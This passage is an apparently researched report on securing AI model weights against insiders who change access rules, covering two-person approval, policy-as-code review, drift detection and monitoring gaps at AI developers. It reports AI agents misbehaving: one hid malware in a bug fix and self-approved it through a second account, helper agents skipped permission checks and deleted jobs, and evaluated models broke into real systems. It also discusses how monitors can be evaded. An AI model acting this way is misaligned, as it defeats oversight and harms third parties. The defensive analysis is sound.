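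The people who investigate a breach also need to be independent. In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp stole gigabytes of data from the technology company that employed him, then tried to extort a ransom while purportedly helping to remedy the breach, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*). If a system's administrators also keep its logs and lead the investigation, the company may be relying on the person responsible for the breach.

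### Restraining an owner or a superior

Ruby Central's case is harder to judge because it ran the service and had a plausible security reason to act. Departing staff should normally lose their access, and attackers had recently used a stolen maintainer account to compromise packages for another programming language. The maintainers argued that the GitHub projects belonged to the people who had built them. The two sides had no agreed rule for deciding who was right.

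A two-person rule might have forced them to negotiate on 10 September, since Shibata would have needed approval from one of the other four administrators and Swandale had reservations. It would probably not have stopped the removals on 18 September. By then Haught was also an administrator, the board had approved the decision, and Shibata was willing to help. When the people at the top agree, a second approval from someone who works for them adds little protection. The approver has to be someone they cannot easily overrule or replace.

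Emde proposed a different safeguard on 14 September. His draft rules required a vote of the existing administrators on any removal that was not for inactivity. This would have protected the maintainers from Ruby Central, but it would also have let a group of administrators stop the operator of a live service from removing one of them. This was a real concern, because four developers rejected any access for a Ruby Central employee when they met on 17 September.

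A delay between approval and effect would have given the maintainers time to object, but it might also have given them time to retaliate. On 9 September a member of Ruby Central's committee had told Haught that Arko and Giddins were sure to know of the plan already, and that he should expect retaliation, possibly including the removal of his own access to the code. When any administrator can remove all the others, both sides have a reason to act first and without notice. Delays therefore work better if nobody can change administrators' rights alone during the wait. If a thief steals an administrator's account, the company still needs to block its access at once, so it might suspend the account immediately and wait before making the removal permanent.

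Some safeguards would have helped regardless of which side was right. schneems recommends that platforms show the effect of a change before anyone makes it, which could have prevented the accidental removals. He also recommends giving everyone affected an explanation. A complete list of each person's access would have shown that the GitHub command removed too much and that Arko still had the root account. According to schneems, the board had not fully discussed how GitHub rights led to control of the live systems. The expansion in the previous section is meant to find such connections.

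People who needed the record of changes also could not see it. Ruby Central's director and committee could not read the highest-level GitHub logs until Haught became an administrator. The public could not check the changes at all because, as LWN explained, GitHub shows people's roles only to members who can edit the code.

### How common are takeovers?

These cases cannot show how often administrators misuse their rights. They are known because a prosecutor brought charges or the people involved argued in public. A company that discovers a quiet change may dismiss the employee and say nothing, and some changes are probably never discovered. Five public takeovers would imply a total of about 50 if one in ten became public, or about 5,000 if one in a thousand did, and these records don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

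A prosecution witness at Childs's trial said that fewer than 0.1% of networks using Cisco equipment needed an intervention like San Francisco's. The figure doesn't measure how often administrators take over systems, since an administrator can misuse permissions without anyone needing outside help to recover the network.

Attempts that a safeguard stopped are also less likely to reach a court or the press. The cases show which controls were missing when something went wrong, but not how often the same controls were missing without harm, or how often those controls worked.

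The motives may also differ at an AI developer. Childs wanted to keep control of his network and revealed himself by refusing a request. Rhyne wanted money and revealed himself by making a demand. Someone who changed an access rule to copy model weights would have no reason to do either. The next section covers changes to the chatbot Grok at the AI developer xAI, which are closer to the fictional developer's situation.

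## What do AI developers and security standards say about changing access rules?

In February 2025 and again in May, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, without the approval that xAI says it expected. A system prompt is the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation to steer the model's answers. Like an access policy, it is a short text that a few people can edit and that affects every later request, although it doesn't decide who may do what to which asset.

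### Two edits to Grok's instructions

In February, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes and said that the person had circumvented it, but did not explain how. The review may have been only a custom, or some accounts may have been able to skip it. Either way, at least one account could change the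 live prompt without a second person's agreement.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It did begin publishing the prompts. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, readers of the public files could see that xAI had recently added a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims, and then that it had deleted the line. But xAI blamed the episode mainly on a change to other code, which had brought old instructions back into use. Published files don't prove that the live system uses the same text and nothing else. The other two promises concern xAI's internal procedures, which outsiders cannot check.

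Users caught both edits quickly because they could see Grok's answers. If someone at an AI developer loosened the rule that protects model weights, the chatbot's answers would not change, so the company would have to find the edit itself.

### Anthropic's controls over access and over changes

Anthropic has described its protections for model weights in several documents since 2023. *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July of that year, recommended that nobody have standing access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

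Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the company had automated its process for granting temporary access to its model weights. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards it applies to models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

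This is a two-person rule for access. The closest thing in the report to a control over the access rules themselves is Anthropic's "change management," which covers the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes to these repositories need additional reviews. Every commit (a recorded set of edits) must carry a cryptographic signature, and particular teams own the most critical files.

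How well this protects the access policy depends on details that Anthropic has not published. If the company keeps its roles and lists of approvers as files in one of these repositories, an edit would need a signature and might need a review. If administrators can also change roles directly in a cloud provider's control panel, they could bypass the repository. A signature shows only whose key signed the edit, not that anyone else agreed to it. Anthropic did not state in the 2025 report who must approve a change to a role, the list of approvers or the number of approvals required.

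That silence is weak evidence about what the company does, because Anthropic described a handful of more than 100 new controls and has good reason not to tell thieves which employees can change the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extends the two-person rule to "other sensitive resources" besides weights. If these include the right to edit the access policy, the two-person rule covers changes to the access rules too. Anthropic removed part of the footnote to this item for public safety.

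The February report also describes three checks on new code. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which contain most of the code that matters for infrastructure. One of Anthropic's Claude models looks for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its real effect, which could reveal that a seemingly routine update loosens access rules. Automated tests check some properties that should never change, for example that two machines barred from exchanging network traffic still cannot do so.

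| Anthropic's stated control | Effect on someone who edits the access policy |
|---|---|
| Second person approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | Blocks a lone editor only if editing the policy counts as a sensitive resource |
| Extra review and signed commits for security repositories | Blocks or records the edit if the policy is in the repository and the change is of a kind that needs review |
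| Invariant tests on infrastructure code | Catch the edit if someone has written a test for the restriction it removes |
| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Shortens the time a thief has with a stolen session; an edit made in that time remains |
| Sensitive operations refused from unapproved networks | Hinders an outside thief but not an employee at work |
| Limits on how fast data can leave secure systems | Slow the copying of weights even after a rule has changed |

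The last control, a limit on how fast data can leave, can help even if the access policy is wrong. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a low limit gives security staff time to notice a copy in progress. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025. Because these limits can also be changed, a careful developer would not give that right to the people who edit the access policy.

### What a second approval is worth

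Anthropic's experience suggests that people stop paying attention when they approve requests all day. Its coding tool, Claude Code, usually asks the user to approve any command that is not on a list of permitted ones. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because users almost never saw a malicious one. Most users had set the tool to accept code changes automatically. A colleague who approves dozens of harmless group changes a week may give a harmful one no more attention. Reviewers might do better if a developer sent them only changes that loosen its most sensitive rules.

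The second approver also has to be a different person. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, August 2026) summarises tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute removed models' normal safeguards and gave them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change to an open-source project with malware hidden inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved.

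Internal company accounts are harder to create than accounts on a public website, but an administrator who can create them could get around a two-person rule in the same way, without changing the rule.

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This frees human reviewers for more important work, but the reviewing model may share weaknesses with the model that wrote the code. In February, Claude Opus 4.5 was the reviewer, while staff mostly worked with its successor, Opus 4.6.

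### Insiders with the most access

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to protect against basic insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or governments that target the company specifically. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone without access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

These definitions fit people who use the weights better than people who change the access rules. At the fictional developer, all 12 custodians would be sophisticated insiders. Each of the five identity administrators can read the weights after two edits, but a literal reader might class them as basic insiders because they have no access to the weights and cannot request it under the written policy. A definition that counted everyone who could obtain access, as the expansion does, would class the administrators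 and the two owners as sophisticated insiders.

According to rud.is, the scope still excluded sophisticated insiders as of August 2026, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could currently stop them or governments with previously unknown attack methods. The company again listed ten controls for model weights, including approval by two people. It removed the caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions.

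Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, recommends much stricter safeguards once models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, a developer should be able to show that malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require compartments, controls or monitoring that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged technical employees. It would also have to address unauthorised changes to the models themselves.

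The controls would bind a chief executive only if they also covered orders to change the rules. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused development to build such protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is stronger against pausing development than against requiring a second approval for rule changes, which would burden a developer far less.

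Anthropic's firmer plans are about keeping records. In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. AI would search these records for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans to strengthen many parts of its security by July 2027. The public roadmap does not state who would approve changes to access rules. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps choose the board can read a fuller version.

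Records could reveal an improper edit to the access rules afterwards if they include the edit and the editor cannot switch them off. rud.is notes that the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's existing system for monitoring internal use of its models could be disabled in simple ways. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking that system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

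### Safeguards that a setting switched off

Two incidents in the August report show how a restriction can disappear without theft or employee dishonesty. In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms.

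A single software flag (an on-off setting) had disabled both the classifiers on this traffic and the record of anything they would have caught, so nothing reached the staff who review such cases. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse, according to rud.is. The post does not explain who set the flag or whether anyone approved it.

A developer could make the same mistake with the access policy for weights, which is separate from the classifiers. Suppose the fictional developer had one setting that suspended the two-person rule for maintenance and also stopped the alerts about single-person reads. If an administrator forgot to switch it back, one person could read the weights without triggering an alert. Changing a restriction and changing the record of its use should therefore require separate permissions.

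In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so staff learned of the problem only from the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the helpers from skipping the checks.

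The software already offered a way to skip the checks, so this happened without anyone editing an access rule. A reviewer who looked only at policy changes would have missed it. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider these errors a significant danger at that model's level of ability, but judged that the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

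### Other developers

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system similar to Anthropic's, in which an internal service called AccessManager sends each access request to approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person, and permissions expire unless renewed. As at the fictional developer, anyone who could edit those policies on their own could bypass the approvals.

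The other large developers have published broader commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends levels of security that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Meta committed in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) to limit access to a model that crossed its critical risk threshold to a small number of experts. xAI said in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that its security could stop a motivated thief without government backing from stealing critical information about its models. A company could make any of these commitments without requiring a second person to approve rule changes, so they don't establish whether any of the three companies has that requirement.

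### Security standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate controls for using a system and for changing it, set out in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Control AC-3(2) asks for two people to authorise privileged commands or other actions that the organisation selects, which could include reading model weights. Control CM-5(4) asks for two people to authorise changes to selected parts of a system. NIST says both people must be qualified to judge whether the change is correct, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

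NIST leaves CM-5(4) out of the standard sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it. The organisation also chooses which parts of the system the control covers, so a developer could apply it to network equipment but not to the access policy and still truthfully claim to have adopted it. Anthropic says that its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but doesn't say which ones.

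If the fictional developer adopts CM-5(4) for edits to the access policy, two identity administrators must approve each edit, and none of the five can lower the approval threshold alone. Either owner still can, by giving administrator rights to two accounts they control and approving the edit from both. As with the ARBAC-style restriction, the number of people who can act alone falls from seven to two. It reaches zero only if the control also covers appointing administrators and owners.

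*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including a group of methods that undermine the access-control system itself. It defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker that a developer could probably resist. SL1 covers amateurs, SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's similarly named ASL scale is separate, but Anthropic refers to RAND's SL4 when it recommends security for more advanced models.

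A draft standard for SL5, version 0.1 of March 2026, requires dual authorisation for operations on the models it protects. Its section on configuration management, where a reader would look for rules about changing systems, contains only a control that restricts computers to approved software. An auditor might argue that lowering the approval threshold for reading a model is an operation on that model, but an administrator could answer that the edit only changed the identity system. The standard would be safer if it explicitly covered changes to the access policy. A June 2026 revision may have changed the March wording.

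### Legal duties

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased model weights, and to audit these authorisations at least every six months. Auditors would catch an administrator who had joined the custodian group and stayed, but they could miss one who joined, copied the weights and left before the audit, unless they also examined the history of changes.

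California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law therefore clearly covers insiders, but the developer chooses the protections. It may also be hard to decide whether a transfer is unauthorised if an administrator first changed the rule to allow it, the same difficulty that arose in prosecuting authorised users in the cases above. A developer could reduce this doubt by stating in its framework that a rule change made without the required approval does not authorise anyone to act on it. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its risk reports.

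## How are access rules reviewed as code, and how does the live system come to differ from them?

Anthropic's change management requires extra review for some edits to security repositories. If a developer also keeps its access policy in such a repository, the practice is called policy as code. The rules are text files, the repository records who changed each line and when, and a program applies the files to the live system. Administrators propose edits to a file instead of changing permissions directly. Changing a rule may then take two people instead of one, so long as nobody can get around the repository or control one of its steps alone.

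### One change from proposal to effect

Suppose the fictional developer moves its policy into a repository and requires an identity administrator other than the author to approve every edit. An engineer wants automated tests to load the strongest model at weekends, when few custodians are at work. The current rule has four lines:

```
asset:               strongest-model-weights
action:              read
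approvers:           custodians
approvals_required:  2
```

The engineer proposes this version:

```
asset:               strongest-model-weights
action:              read
approvers:           custodians
approvals_required:  2
exceptions:
  - requester:           weekend-test-jobs
    approvals_required:  0    # remove after 30 June
```

This change loosens the rule, because it allows a request that the old rule refused. A hurried reviewer might think the exception is minor because the original four lines are intact. But the file doesn't list who can start a weekend test job. If 60 engineers can start one and choose what it does, each of them could now read the weights without asking anyone. The software ignores the note about 30 June because it is a comment, so the exception will last until somebody deletes it.

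The proposal passes through six steps:

1. **Edit.** The engineer changes a copy of the file and opens a pull request, a proposal to replace the current version with the new one.
2. **Automated tests.** Software checks that the file is well formed and runs any tests the developer has written. A test that looks only for "approvals_required: 2" near the top of the file would pass. A test of the invariant that every read needs two approvals would fail, and the next section covers tools that can prove such statements.
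3. **Required review.** The repository has a list of the people responsible for each file. It blocks the pull request until someone on the list approves.
4. **Merge.** The new text becomes part of the main version, which the developer treats as its official policy.
5. **Signed deployment.** A build server works out which live permissions have to change and signs the instructions with a cryptographic key. The signature shows that they came from the build server and that nobody altered them afterwards.
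6. **Application.** A deployment account, which belongs to a program, checks the signature and changes the permissions at the cloud provider. The weekend jobs can now read the weights.

Each step after the edit depends on other files, settings or accounts, and someone can change those too.

| Step | How someone could defeat it | Who could do this at the fictional developer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Weaken or delete a test | Anyone who can edit test files without special review |
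| Required review | Add a second account to the list of reviewers, or switch the requirement off | The two owners, and anyone who can get an edit to the list merged |
| Merge | Use an exemption from the review rule | The two owners, if the rule exempts them |
| Signed deployment | Make the build server sign a different policy | The engineers who run the build server |
| Application | Use the deployment account's credentials, or change permissions in the cloud provider's control panel | Anyone who holds those credentials, and the five identity administrators if they kept their direct rights |

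GitHub, for example, takes the list of reviewers from the existing main version, so an author can't add a friendly reviewer and use that person's approval in the same pull request. An author could still change the list first, in a separate pull request that looks like a routine update after a reorganisation, so GitHub recommends giving the list an owner as well. If the list names several people for a file, approval from any one of them is normally enough. By default, an approval can remain valid after the author makes further edits. Test instructions usually come from the proposed version, so an author may be able to weaken a test and the policy in the same pull request.

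The expansion used earlier to count people with access also applies to these files. Someone who can edit the list of reviewers can arrange approval for a policy change that gives them access to the weights. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the policy, as do the tests, the repository settings, the build server and the deployment account.

Moving the access rules to a repository doesn't by itself reduce the number of people who can change them alone. If the five identity administrators can still use the cloud provider's control panel, they and the two owners can each act alone, as before. If the developer takes away the administrators' access to it, only the two owners remain. But if four engineers run the build server and each can make it sign whatever they like, the total is six. Those four might never have had a background check, because nobody thought of them as having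 access to the weights.

### How many faults reviewers catch

There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch a bad change to an access rule. In a related experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with known security flaws (Edmundson and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None found every flaw, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. These reviewers knew they were looking for security problems, which someone approving routine changes may not be thinking about. On the other hand, an access rule is usually much shorter than a web application.

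Short changes can still be hard to judge because their effect depends on information outside the change. A reviewer of the weekend exception would have to find out who can start the jobs. The build server could work this out and add a line to the pull request such as "60 more people will be able to read the weights without approval." A reviewer would be much less likely to miss that line than the word "exceptions".

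Developers can also have software screen changes and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its own AI agents. One program flags worrying behaviour, a second cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, points out that for two of the figures Anthropic published, the second program also discards most of the real problems. Repeated misbehaviour will probably still come to light if the discarded cases are random, but if they follow a pattern, a person or model that learned it could avoid detection.

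The figures cover agents' actions, not policy edits, so they don't show how well a similar filter would work on access rules. A developer could avoid the problem for its most sensitive files by having a person review every change that loosens access. Few changes should affect the rule that protects the strongest model's weights.

### Changes written by AI

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Its automated review of pull requests also uses Claude Opus 4.8. thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. That may be wrong, since the automated review could supplement the human review that Anthropic described in February.

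If an AI agent wrote the weekend exception, the engineer who asked for it might be able to approve it. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but an agent with its own account counts as the author. The record would then show two accounts even though only one person had considered the change. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent by not counting the approval of the person who assigned the task. A company that builds its own agents needs a similar rule.

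Another option is to have a second copy of the model review the work. How much this adds depends on whether the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the first check. Suppose that each of two checks misses a harmful change with probability *m*, and that the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 40% of harmful changes and their misses are unrelated, 16% of harmful changes will get past both. That figure rises to 28% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 40% if they always miss the same changes. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a second reviewer with different weaknesses from the first can be more useful than a slightly better one with the same weaknesses. Using another company's model might reduce the correlation, though models trained on similar text may share blind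 spots. The developer would also have to show a competitor its security rules.

Models can criticise their own developer's work to some extent. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to check the draft for misrepresentations and omissions. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and another was that Anthropic had withheld an informative incident entirely when it could have published a general description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it did not have time to address the first two more fully.

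That review was advisory, whereas a required reviewer can block a change until the author fixes it. For a change that loosens access to weights, the required reviewer should be a person who neither asked for the edit nor directed the agent that wrote it. A model can also review the change and may spot an effect the person overlooked. No agent should be a required reviewer, because whoever controls the agent would then control an approval.

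### How the live system drifts

If the reviewer rejects the weekend exception, the policy file still requires two approvals for every read. However, the permissions on the live system may differ from those in the file, and this difference is called drift.

The simplest way for the live rules to come to differ from the repository is for someone to edit them in the cloud provider's control panel. An identity administrator with direct rights could take a few minutes to lower the approval threshold to one, and the repository would not record the change. The next routine deployment might restore the old threshold, depending on how the deployment program works. If it did so without recording the difference, it would also remove the clearest sign of the edit.

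Many direct edits are urgent fixes made in good faith. If the approval system fails and customers' requests stop working, an engineer may give the servers direct permission to read the weights. Once service is back, nothing reminds anyone to withdraw that permission. Urgent fixes also tend to be too broad. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, found that administrators dealing with a refused request sometimes granted more access than was needed, partly because error messages didn't show which permission was missing.

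Permissions can also spread by inheritance. On Google Cloud, a permission granted on a folder applies to every project inside it. Suppose an analytics team can read everything in one folder, and someone moves the project that holds the model weights into it. The team can now read the weights, although no one has edited an access rule. Changing an asset's label can have a similar effect, which a later section covers.

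An exception that outlives its purpose counts as drift only if the live system no longer matches the declared policy. If the reviewer had approved the weekend exception, the file and the live system would both still contain it in July. A program comparing the two would find no difference, even though the reviewer expected the exception to end in June. If the file has a real end date but the software checks it only during deployments, the exception stays in force past that date until the next deployment, which is drift. Having the policy engine check the date on every request is safer, and Amazon's access policies allow this.

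### Detecting drift

Developers can compare the declared policy with the live system on a schedule, set an alert for every permission change, or have a program reverse unapproved changes.

A nightly comparison of the live rules with the code takes 12 hours on average to find an edit made at a random time of day, and it can miss short edits altogether. If an administrator loosens a rule for one hour and then restores it, the comparison has a one in 24 chance of running during that hour.

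Alerts depend on the cloud provider's audit log, which records permission changes as they happen, so even a brief edit leaves a record. Amazon's log normally delivers entries within about five minutes. A suspicious change is hard to tell from hundreds of legitimate ones. If all approved changes go through the deployment account, the developer can send an alert whenever any other account changes a permission. This rule would miss a thief using the deployment account.

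Automatic reversion is the fastest way to undo changes made outside the reviewed files. Argo CD, a widely used deployment tool, can restore the declared settings within seconds if the customer turns that option on. But it could also undo an engineer's emergency repair while the service is still down. The program needs the right to edit permissions, so it adds another administrator account that an attacker could take over. It also enforces whatever the file contains, so if someone gets a harmful edit merged, it will undo attempts to fix that edit in the live system.

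| Method | Typical time to detect an edit | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly comparison | About 12 hours | Edits reversed before the next run | Slow response |
| Alert on each change | Minutes | Changes in systems that don't write to the log | Staff have to investigate alerts |
| Automatic reversion | Seconds to minutes | Harmful edits that someone merged into the policy file | Can undo emergency repairs |

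How fast a detection method must be depends on how quickly someone could copy the model. Two terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. An alert after five minutes might leave time to stop the copy, but a nightly comparison would usually come too late. If the developer limited outgoing data to ten megabytes a second, the copy would take more than two days, and even the nightly comparison could help.

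All three methods cover only what the developer has set them to watch. Terraform, a common tool for policy as code, compares only the resources it manages, so if an administrator creates a new role by hand and lets it read the weights, the comparison won't include that role. The developer can reduce this problem by getting a list of every account that can read the weights from the cloud provider and comparing it with the approved list. It can also test the live system by having an account without permission try to read a harmless file that has the same protection as the weights. If the read succeeds, the live system is allowing access it shouldn't, even if the policy file is correct.

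Partial monitoring can also make a tool seem more thorough than it is. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use covers 25% of the potentially impactful actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Rud.is also reports that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the sampling is random, it would take about 350 bad requests to have an even chance of catching one at the 0.2% rate, while three would give a better than even chance at 25%. The low rate may be reasonable for a very large volume of mostly harmless traffic, but it gives little protection against a single serious action.

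Anyone who can switch off a detection tool can avoid it. At the fictional developer, an identity administrator planning to copy the weights would first disable the alerts if the same account could do both. A separate team should therefore control the tool, and another system should raise an alarm if the tool stops sending reports.

Anthropic left the simple ways to disable its monitoring out of the public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. When it asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned these methods. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that knew about them and wanted to hide it would have given the same answer. METR's researcher found no weaknesses as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi suggests treating any attempt to turn off monitoring as a loud alarm in itself.

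### Anthropic's missing safeguards

In the contractor incident in Anthropic's August report, classifiers against biological weapons did not run for eleven months. The public accounts suggest that this was an omission made worse by a design fault, rather than drift.

Drift means that a system has moved away from its declared policy. The contractor platforms had lacked the classifiers since Anthropic introduced them, so they had never been in the correct state. Anthropic has also admitted that its February risk report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. If nobody had written down that the classifiers had to run there, comparing the declared and live settings would not have revealed that they were missing.

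The design fault was in the software flag that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic meant the flag only for internal use, but it applied to traffic from people employed by outside vendors. Anthropic could have found both problems by testing every route to its models with a request that the classifiers should block. On this route, nothing would have blocked or logged the request.

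Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent in the period, part of about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

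This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker about the other 378. Anthropic believes a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the work. If five of the 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of them, and the reader would still have had to recognise it. Anthropic thinks real harm was very unlikely, partly because most conversations were short. It also concluded that other, unknown gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought, and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

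Software flaws can also cause failures. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-labelling platform to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

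The agents that deleted other jobs could skip permission checks because nobody had removed the old instructions allowing it, much like an exception left in place after it expired. The agents were unmonitored because of an omission, as Anthropic wasn't logging any AI use by the employee involved.

The closest case to drift concerns training data. Anthropic had decided to keep certain transcripts of models behaving deceptively out of its training data, because a model might learn the behaviour from them. thezvi quotes the company's finding that someone had misconfigured the filters, which failed to remove the transcripts for several model generations. Staff found out only when they investigated worrying behaviour in a recent model. Anthropic now suspects that every production model with knowledge from after December 2024 trained on some of the transcripts. The live system didn't follow the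 intended rule, but teams disagreed about what the filters should do, so there may have been no single declared policy to compare it with.

Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations in which models could reach the internet when they were not supposed to, and some broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, but thezvi points out that it noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted the review. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, later wrote to Anthropic to complain that it had not fully answered whether there were others. If the declared configuration blocked the internet and the live one didn't, this was drift, and comparing the two would have caught it. If the declared configuration itself allowed access by mistake, Anthropic would have had to try connecting to the internet from inside the evaluation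 to find the mistake.

| Failure at Anthropic | Time before detection | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No biological classifiers on contractor platforms | About 11 months | Omission, made worse by a flag that also disabled logging |
| Contractors' use of an API key | Several weeks | Software flaw |
| Helper agents without permission checks | Not reported | Outdated instructions and a gap in monitoring |
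| Deceptive transcripts in training data | Several model generations | Misconfigured filters, close to drift |
| Internet access during evaluations | Not reported; found in a later review | Misconfiguration, possibly drift |

These incidents suggest that even a developer that invests heavily in safety can overlook a missing control for months, and that outside tips or visible damage may reveal it before routine checks do. None of them involved an edit to the rules protecting model weights. Anthropic's disclosures make it look worse than developers that publish less, so the disclosures can't be used to rank companies.

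Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that its monitoring now covered most other internal use of AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It is harder to guard against an employee who wants weaker safeguards and has the right to change the controls.

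## Can software prove that a rule change breaks no restriction?

Software can check a rule change against every possible request, whereas a human reviewer can think of only a few that it might affect. This method, called automated reasoning, would have caught the weekend exception in the previous section, because that exception lets an account read the weights with no approvals. The result is a mathematical proof, but it covers only the rules and the restriction that someone has given the software.

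### Searching for a newly allowed request

We can treat a policy P as a function that takes a request *r* and returns either "allow" or "deny". Suppose an edit replaces P with P′. The edit grants nothing new if no request *r* has P′(*r*) = allow and P(*r*) = deny. If such a request exists, the edit is a loosening change.

To check a rule change, a program translates the old policy P and the new policy P′ into logical formulas. It then passes P′ ∧ ¬P ("the new policy allows it and the old one doesn't") to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample, a specific request that the edit newly allows. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved that the edit grants nothing new. It may also run out of time without reaching an answer. Testing every request individually would take far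 too long, since a folder name of ten lowercase letters alone has 141 trillion possible values.

Suppose the fictional developer keeps its strongest model in a folder called `atlas` and a small practice model in `atlas-mini`. Two rules govern reading:

```
allow read on atlas/*        if approvals >= 2
allow read on atlas-mini/*   if requester is in testers
```

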